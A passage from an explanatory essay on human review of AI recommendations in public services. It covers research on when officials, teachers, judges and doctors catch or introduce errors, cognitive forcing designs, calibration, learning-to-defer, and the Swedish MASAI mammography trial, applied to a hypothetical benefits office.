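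At the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score calculated from administrative records. For a time, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

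The workers had information the algorithm lacked, because they had heard from the caller. Someone who has just listened to a teacher describe a child's injuries has good reason to doubt a low score. The type of error may also explain why these workers seem to have done better than most of the bail judges. A miscalculated score can conflict with evidence the worker already has, but when a bail algorithm gives a low score to someone who later misses a court date, there may have been nothing in the file or the courtroom to reveal the mistake.

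*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of these screening decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the difference between the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. With the workers' decisions, it was 9%. In interviews, the workers said they assessed the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The smaller disparity does not establish that they identified more of the children in danger.

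### Teachers who were shown a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals correct an error when the evidence against it is in front of them. The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one pupil's work in the teacher's own subject, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the pupil's five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers also randomised whether the proposed mark was labelled as coming from a human colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

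| Proposed mark of 5/10 | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The raw averages differ by about 14%. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient, but the interval for that result is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark. However, a combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between the harsh and lenient versions.

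The label accounts for only a small part of the error. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. Even with the colleague label, the average gap was almost half of those three points in the harsh version and nearly two-thirds in the lenient one. Many teachers therefore failed to correct the mark, whoever had supposedly given it, even though they could have checked it by counting the correct answers.

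The AI label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. This gives some reason to doubt that an office's most technically confident staff would make the best reviewers. But the intervals overlap for some of the groups, so it is weak evidence that such staff would be worse.

After giving their mark, the teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect each rating accounted for. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 0.143 points, or 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the analysis took each one separately.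 In the lenient version, all five ratings worked in the opposite direction. Teachers rated the AI lower than the colleague, and these lower ratings were associated with marks closer to the fair one.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see harshness as a sign of competence, but their data support this only to a limited extent. Perceived ability could explain the larger gap only if the AI label raised it, yet teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the difference was smaller in the harsh one. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so those who had let the 5 stand may have rated the grader highly to justify that decision.

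The experiment also differed greatly from ordinary marking. Each teacher marked one piece of work in a survey that took a median of about seven minutes, and no real pupil's grade depended on it. The teachers knew nothing about the AI's past accuracy. Real marking is more ambiguous, which might make teachers rely on the AI more or think for themselves more. Since every proposed mark was wrong, the experiment measures something like a catch rate but nothing like a false-override rate, which is how often teachers would replace a correct mark with a wrong one.

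The checklist also excluded private information. In their comments, teachers mentioned pupils who had been ill, had learning difficulties or came from abusive homes, and doubted that an AI could take this into account. A teacher who knows such things has information that the AI lacks, but whether it should change the mark depends on what the mark is for. A school that wants marks to measure only the work on the page would count a sympathetic override as an error.

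### Overriding for some people and not for others

Suppose the benefits system wrongly refuses 100 applicants with local names and 100 with foreign names, and the official corrects 50 refusals in the first group and 30 in the second. Her catch rate is 0.4, which might be respectable, but her selective overriding has introduced a disparity that was not in the AI's errors. An office that looks only at her overall figures will miss the disparity.

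In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm. The algorithm's advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race.

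Stevenson and Doleac found a related pattern in real sentencing decisions in Virginia, where judges' departures from algorithmic advice varied with the offender's age, marital status, employment and race (also summarised in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). Black offenders received longer sentences, which may reflect bias. Some of the other departures are harder to interpret because a sentencing judge, unlike the bail judges, may legitimately consider more than the risk of reoffending.

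*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this tendency. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Participants did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert in any of the experiments. The Greek teachers deferred more to the algorithm only when the mark was too harsh, so a general preference for machine advice explains neither set of results well.

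The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would correct discrimination by the AI itself. In its experiment, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Discrimination is also hard to spot because it seldom shows in a single file.

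### Losing confidence after a visible mistake

Reviewers can also override too much because they have seen the system fail. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with money at stake. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

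In the benefits office, an official who sees the AI refuse a pensioner for failing to look for work may distrust its next fifty recommendations, most of which are sound. Such an error is good evidence of how the system handles other pensioners, but it may be poor evidence of its accuracy in ordinary cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, raising the false-override rate from 2% to 5% was enough to make the review reduce accuracy instead of improving it.

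Later research found that aversion to algorithms is not universal and can change. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In the Greek experiment, even though the AI's mark was plainly wrong, teachers deferred to it more than to a colleague's when it was harsh.

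### When an override is likely to help

An override is most likely to be right when it rests on a relevant fact that the model did not have. An official who has confirmed an applicant's wages by telephone has such a fact, but one who thinks the form looks suspicious may not. How many of these facts an official has depends on what information the model uses. The bail algorithm used a short list of characteristics, so judges had plenty of other information to consider, but most of them still did worse than the algorithm. A model that processes every letter and case note leaves the official with less private information, mainly what she can learn by asking someone.

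She also has to give the fact its proper weight, which the weaker judges failed to do with out-of-state addresses. Neither seniority nor a high override rate identified the judges who could do this, so an office has to look at results. An office can do that more easily than a court, because it can reopen a refused claim and check whether the applicant was entitled to the money. If it distributes files at random, it can also compare its officials fairly. It could then give more discretion to those whose overrides improve decisions, and ask the others to take their doubts to a colleague before overriding.

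Some good overrides point to a fault in the system that the office should fix. If officials keep turning refusals into grants and are usually right, the system's threshold probably leads it to refuse too many applicants, and changing it will also help those whose files reach a less attentive official. The office should check this separately for different groups of applicants, because overrides that improve decisions on average can still leave one group with more of the uncorrected errors.

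## Whether the reviewer should judge before seeing the AI's answer

A benefits system usually puts the AI's recommendation at the top of the file, so the official sees it before she reads any evidence. If decisions can wait a week, the office can instead hide the recommendation until she has recorded her own answer, show it only if she asks, or hold it back for a set time while she reads. All three are cognitive forcing designs, which make people think before they accept advice.

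Designs that delay the AI's advice work poorly for urgent decisions, because the advice may arrive too late to use. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on medical emergencies in which the AI's recommendation appeared only after a spoken account of the case. In about a third of cases, participants had already answered before it appeared.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer and on one's own

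The first answer a person sees can anchor her later judgement, as a risk score can anchor a judge's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how strongly a suggested answer can influence people. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of this difference may be due to deference to a system they had come to trust, rather than anchoring.

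An official who judges first can compare the AI's recommendation with her own answer. If she has worked out that the applicant's income is below the limit and the AI puts it above, she knows which figure to check. But her own answer can anchor her too. Once she has written "refuse", she may defend that decision and dismiss the AI's correct finding that one payment was a refund.

The second danger overlaps with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends different remedies for anchoring and confirmation bias. A delay, or a requirement to consider several answers at the start, may be enough to weaken an anchor. Correcting confirmation bias often takes more effort, such as deliberately searching for evidence against the preferred answer. An office that asks an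 official for a first answer could therefore also ask what would change her mind.

Reviewers who judge before seeing the AI's answer are less likely to anchor on it, which helps only when the AI is wrong. But they may also cling to their own answer, which does harm when the AI is right. Whether they should judge first therefore depends partly on how accurate the AI is.

### The first test of cognitive forcing with AI

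Before AI, doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs as forms of cognitive forcing, and attempts to teach cognitive forcing had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training, and another study in which training made no difference to medical students.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to how AI advice is presented. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The three forcing designs withheld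 the suggestion at first. Participants had to click to see it in one, give their own answer first in another, and wait 30 seconds in the third.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, but people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. With or without forcing, people using the AI did worse than the AI alone would have.

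The results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having reviewers answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI's advice was wrong, they also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An office that chose a design based on its officials' preferences might well pick the one that caught the fewest errors.

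Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing mainly helped people who scored high on it. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in the high-scoring half, and from 50% to 37% in the other half, where the change was not significant. However, the low scorers' catch rate rose from 9% to 26%, almost as much as the high scorers' (8% to 29%). The high scorers' advantage was clearer when the answer also had to include the best replacement. They were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice.

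### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether judging first helps people notice that a system is malfunctioning. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and could revise both after seeing the AI's answer.

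The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Judging first had no overall effect across the four blocks, and the difference in the last block may be chance, since each group had only 24 people. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, is about −2 to 27 percentage points.

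The first answers of participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer serve as an unaided baseline. The accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly across the blocks, but from the second block onwards, accuracy after the AI's advice was below this baseline. In the last block, every correct first answer contradicted the AI, and participants abandoned so many of them that their final accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Anchoring more firmly on their own answers would have protected them.

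The mismatched traces cannot easily explain this loss, because participants had the same sound and trace before and after seeing the advice. The mismatch does make the difference between the two groups harder to interpret. Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate its effect from that of an AI that was always wrong. They also cannot rule out order effects, because the blocks always came in the same order.

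Only 12.5% of participants mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system. If so few people notice a collapse within 40 cases, a slow decline over months is probably even harder to notice. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure made people doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system.

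Given that figure, deferring was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and makes her errors independently of the AI. If the AI is 96% accurate, then in 1,000 cases it will be right and she will be wrong 192 times, while she will be right and it will be wrong only 32 times, so she should defer in most disagreements. But across the experiment the AI was right only half the time, and at that rate she would be right in four out of five disagreements. An accuracy figure is a form of transparency, and an out-of-date one can lead a careful reviewer to abandon correct answers.

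### Trainee teachers with misleading advice

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a clear benefit from judging first. Yan randomised 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university into three groups of 80. One group judged before seeing the AI's recommendation, one saw the recommendation first and one had no AI. For each of the 12 main items, the trainees read about a classroom situation and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

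In the two AI groups, half of the recommendations were right and half contained a plausible error. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the assumption that the silence meant low engagement.

When the AI's advice was misleading, people who judged first answered correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first (odds ratio 1.91, 95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). Those who judged first copied both parts of the wrong recommendation in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% in the other group. They did about as well under misleading advice as the group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse than the group without AI.

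When the advice was good, the two AI groups were right in 65.2% and 66.2% of cases, and both did better than the group without AI. People who judged first still took good advice, changing a wrong answer to the right one in 19.5% of these cases.

However, the loss in accuracy when the AI is right remains uncertain. Yan's adjusted odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13, so the loss could be substantial. This matters for an office whose AI is usually right. Suppose the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 claims and judging first has the same effects on the office's officials. A gain of 16 percentage points on the 100 wrong recommendations adds 16 right decisions. If accuracy on the other 900 falls by one point, as in the raw averages, the office loses 9 right decisions, for a net gain of 7. If it falls by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.82, the office loses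 about 40, for a net loss of about 24.

Yan excluded 22 people who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast, but including everyone in the AI groups gave a similar result under misleading advice. A more serious limitation is that only the group that saw the AI's answer first was prompted to reread the scenario before giving a final answer. The experiment therefore compares two whole procedures and cannot isolate the effect of writing down an answer first.

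### Why judging first may have helped the teachers and not the doctors

The trainee teachers could go back to the text and find the sentence about the pupil's notes. The doctors could replay a recording, but a faint murmur that was ambiguous the first time probably stayed ambiguous. An independent answer is easier to defend when the person can point to evidence, and Yan's participants also had to choose a rationale. Someone reviewing a benefits file can point to evidence in it, as in the classroom scenarios, except where the decision depends on something like a blurred scan of a signature.

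The doctors also had the 96% figure as a reason to defer, and they saw the system work well at first. Yan's description of the procedure includes no accuracy figure, and half of the recommendations were misleading throughout. People who see errors early and often may learn to trust their own answers, although Yan's participants received no feedback on individual items.

Differences in expertise are a less convincing explanation. The doctors had more training, but nearly half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment reported no professional experience, and they rated their own skill at the task as middling on average. Neither experiment tested experienced reviewers who handle such cases every day. The gap extends beyond these two experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used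 novices.

In both experiments, the AI also made far more errors than an office would tolerate, and participants could not set a case aside to get another document, as a reviewer with spare time could. The results therefore leave open whether judging first helps an experienced official whose system is right nine times in ten and who can call the employer when she disagrees with it.

A trial with doctors and a more reliable AI found little difference between judging first and using the AI from the start. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, a model that is now far out of date. Doctors who judged first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. The three-point difference in final scores was not significant (95% interval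 −1.7 to 7.6), but the second group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. This fits the idea that sticking to one's own answer lowers accuracy when the advice is mostly good.

The transcripts also suggested that the doctors' answers had influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. A benefits office that wants two separate opinions should keep the official's first answer out of the AI's input.

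### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested other arrangements on a task in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When participants had to ask for its answer, they did so in only 26.5% of cases. They tended to ask when they were unsure, and then followed the answer more readily than people who saw it automatically. By not asking, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed correct advice they needed. Overall accuracy did not change.

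In another experiment, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were right in 93.2% of cases, not significantly different from the figure of about 92.3% when they saw the advice from the start. Surprisingly, judging first led people to reject correct advice less often but also to catch fewer errors. The reported percentages imply that the false-override rate fell from about 6% to 4%, and the catch rate from about 72% to 62%.

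The catch rate fell because people often made the same mistake as the AI. Their first answers were wrong for 10.6% of the pairs that the AI got right and 25.6% of the pairs it got wrong. When both were wrong, they agreed, so no warning appeared. An official who misreads an ambiguous payslip the same way the system does will also see no disagreement to investigate.

The office could also have the official and the AI decide separately, so that the official doesn't have to judge the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which the answer stands if the person and the AI agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. This procedure was more accurate than giving a person AI advice in all ten datasets the researchers examined, including medical diagnosis and the detection of misinformation. The researchers think this is because people cannot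 tell good advice from bad well enough to benefit from choosing whether to follow it.

Suppose the AI decides 900 of 1,000 claims correctly, each official would decide 850 correctly alone, and all their errors are independent. The AI and the first official would agree on 765 right answers and 15 wrong ones. A second official would decide the other 220 claims and get 187 right, for a total of 952 correct decisions. The real figure would be lower if some files mislead everyone, as some of the face pairs seem to have done. Officials would also have to make 1,220 decisions, each without help from the AI.

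### What the extra time buys

In the trial with GPT-4, doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they had the AI from the start. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. An extra 57 seconds per claim would add about 16 hours to an office's work on 1,000 claims. In Yan's experiment, the group that saw the AI first took somewhat longer, perhaps because it had an additional review step.

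Judging first would probably add more time in a benefits office than these figures suggest. Participants in both experiments knew that researchers were studying their decisions and had reason to read each case properly. Officials who see the recommendation first may save time by skimming the file, and judging first would remove that saving. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent judgement may help people keep their diagnostic skills, but their experiment did not test this.

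An office can limit the drawbacks by requiring a first answer only where it is likely to do most good. In the earlier example, 60 of the AI's 300 refusals and 40 of its 700 grants were wrong, and a wrongful refusal did three units of harm and a wrongful grant did one. Suppose judging first raises accuracy by 16 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 4.5 when the AI is right. Requiring a first answer for refusals would then prevent about 10 wrongful refusals and add about 11 wrongful grants, reducing harm by nearly 20 units. Requiring one for grants would prevent about 6 wrongful grants but add about 30 wrongful refusals, increasing harm by more than 80 units. The accuracy figures come from trainee teachers, so the office would have to replace them with measurements of its own officials.

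It would also have to hide how it selects files. If the screen asks for a first answer only when the AI has recommended refusal, officials will soon realise this and know the AI's answer before they open the file. Also asking for a first answer on a fair number of files where the AI recommended a grant would prevent this, but it would add some work and perhaps a few more errors on those files.

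## Using the system's confidence to decide which cases a person sees

Many AI systems estimate the probability that each recommendation is correct, so an office could adopt the high-probability recommendations without review and have officials decide the other cases. Officials would then spend their time on the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. This works only if the probabilities are accurate and the officials do better than the system on the cases they receive.

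### How a system's confidence is calculated and checked

A classifier, a model that chooses among fixed options, calculates a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. The system's confidence in a recommendation is the probability of the recommended option. The usual method raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the scores are 2.0 for refusing a claim and 0.6 for granting it, the results are 7.4 and 1.8, so the system recommends refusal with a confidence of 7.4/9.2, or 80%.

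Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, obtained a similar figure from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They asked it whether a statement was true or false, then divided the probability it gave to "true" as the next word by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Newer models that reason before answering don't readily provide these probabilities, so researchers have to ask the model to state a percentage. The answers are often round numbers and so less precise.

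Confidence is calibrated if recommendations with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To check this, the office can group past recommendations by confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share that were right. If only 65 of 100 recommendations with 80% confidence were right, the system is overconfident. A calibrated system would usually get between 72 and 88 right, so a gap of 8 or less may be due to chance. The office can correct the overconfidence by replacing 80% with 65%. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with 200 groups of statements that other people had already checked.

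For this, the office needs someone to establish the right answer in each of a random sample of files, because appeals reveal only some of the errors.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help an office choose which files a person should see. A system that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every file is perfectly calibrated, but the office can't use its scores to choose between files because they are all the same.

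### When to send a case to a person

The office should send a case to an official when the expected loss is lower if she decides than if the system does. Expected loss is the sum of the harm from each possible error multiplied by its probability, plus the cost of the official's time if she decides.

An older method, dating back to Chow (1970), assigns a fixed penalty, c, to passing a case to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the system should then decide a case only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it would pass on every case where its confidence is below 80%. But this method assumes that the person is equally good at every kind of case.

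Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. The older method would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should keep more of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues proved that the older method is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

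When all errors do equal harm, Mozannar and Sontag's rule is to defer to the person if they are at least as likely as the model to be right. The person may have information that the model lacks, so the model has to estimate this likelihood from records of the person's past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag train the model to treat "defer" as one more possible answer, so that it can be fitted mainly to the cases the person finds hard. If officials were excellent at disability claims, for instance, the model could be fitted mainly to income calculations. They show that training the model first, estimating the person's accuracy separately and comparing the two can fail with a simple model, because a simple model fitted to every case may do badly on all of them. Much of the testing in both papers used simulated experts, however, so it gives little evidence of how the method would work in an office.

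The rule also allows for errors that do different amounts of harm. Suppose again that a wrongful refusal does three units of harm and a wrongful grant one, and that sending a file to an official has an expected loss of 0.3 units, counting both her errors and her time. If an applicant has a 10% chance of being entitled to the benefit, refusing has the same expected loss (3 × 0.1). At a 70% chance, so does granting (1 × 0.3). The system should therefore refuse below 10%, grant above 70% and send the official everything in between. This means it needs over 90% confidence to refuse alone, but only over 70% to grant.

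### Dividing 1,000 claims

Suppose the benefits system has high confidence in its recommendations on 700 of 1,000 claims and gets 686 of them (98%) right. It has low confidence on the other 300 and gets 214 (71%) right. (These are not the 300 claims it recommended refusing in the earlier example.) On its own, the system gets 900 claims right. If officials decide the 300 low-confidence claims without seeing its recommendations and get 80% right, they add 240 right decisions to the system's 686, for a total of 926. When officials reviewed every claim in the first example, the total was only 895, and they had to make more than three times as many decisions.

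We assumed earlier that officials would get 850 of all 1,000 claims right on their own, so they must get about 610 of the 700 high-confidence claims right, or 87%. They are much less accurate than the system on those claims but more accurate on the uncertain ones, so this division gives each group of claims to whichever is more accurate.

The extra 26 right decisions are worth the officials' time only if errors cost enough. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds the fee for consulting an expert to that expert's expected loss. If an error costs €400 and an official's decision costs €40, the average expected loss on an uncertain claim is €115 with the system and €120 with the official, so the office would save money by leaving all 300 to the system. If an error costs €4,000, the figures are €1,147 and €840, so the officials are well worth paying.

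The 14 errors among the 700 confident claims still take effect, and nobody sees them. Having an official review all 700 would probably create more errors than it fixed. The better official from the earlier example, with a catch rate of 0.4 and a false-override rate of 0.02, would correct about 6 errors and wrongly override about 14 correct decisions.

The office can instead investigate a random sample of the confident claims. A sample of 50 would contain one error on average, but would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the office would need to sample about 135. Sampling can show what kinds of mistake the system makes when it is confident and whether they are becoming more common, but it won't correct the errors outside the sample.

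### Radiologists who did no better with AI predictions

In this example, officials decide the uncertain claims without seeing the system's recommendation. An experiment with radiologists suggests that withholding it can be the better choice.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The AI, published in 2019, gave a probability for each of several findings. The researchers judged accuracy against the average assessment of five experienced chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

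The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' verdict. Readings also took 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced the average deviation from the verdict by 4%.

The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction when it was nearly certain that a finding was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. More evidence should not make people do worse on average if they combine it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined it. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 would be correct for both. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both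 came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, and the AI gives a 40% probability of disease based on the same shadow. Because 40% is higher than the usual frequency of the disease, she takes it as further evidence and raises her estimate, even though she has already taken the shadow into account. If she already thought disease was likely, the AI's 40% may even be a reason to lower her estimate. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' estimates rose on average, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same mistake mathematically as correlation neglect. A benefits official could also make it by treating the system's uncertainty about a payslip as new evidence when she has read the payslip herself.

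Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung. The AI alone did better than a radiologist who could see its prediction when it was confident, but when it was uncertain, radiologists generally did better without seeing the prediction. If missing a diagnosis was considered serious enough, the best division gave 51% of cases to radiologists, mostly without the AI's prediction. If radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own evidence, the best division would have had them read many more cases with the prediction.

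This was calculated from the experiment's data, assuming that radiologists would read the selected cases the same way they had read the full mix. The fact-checking study in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* put such a division into practice. In its second stage, 2,000 online participants judged whether statements were true, with GPT-4o's calibrated probability either shown or hidden.

| Who decided | Right answers |
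|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI gave the best results, and showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain ones made no significant difference. The advantage over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points and may shrink as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people would still be better placed to decide 13.9% of the statements, but overall accuracy would barely improve. An office that replaces its system therefore has to measure again which files its officials decide better than the new system does.

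### The Swedish mammography trial

An organisation can also use a system's output to decide how many people review each case, without letting the system decide any case alone. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. An AI system gave every mammogram in the intervention group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or more.

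The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings between April 2021 and December 2022. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises two earlier analyses, which found that AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers they detected by 29%.

A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. The trial's final results, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore focus on interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88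 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but the 95% interval is too wide to establish that AI support reduced these cancers.

Other results favoured AI support more clearly. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. The share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come from recalling more healthy women.

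These radiologists did well while seeing the AI's output, but that doesn't necessarily conflict with the chest X-ray experiment. MASAI compared a whole new procedure with the old one, so its results can't separate the effect of giving high-risk mammograms a second reading from the effect of the marks. They also can't show whether the radiologists would have done better with the scores hidden.

A benefits office could copy the procedure by having one official decide most claims and two decide the riskiest. The office would find it harder to measure the errors the officials missed, because an applicant who was wrongly refused may never contact it again, whereas a woman with an interval cancer will usually return to a doctor.

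### Showing the confidence to the reviewer

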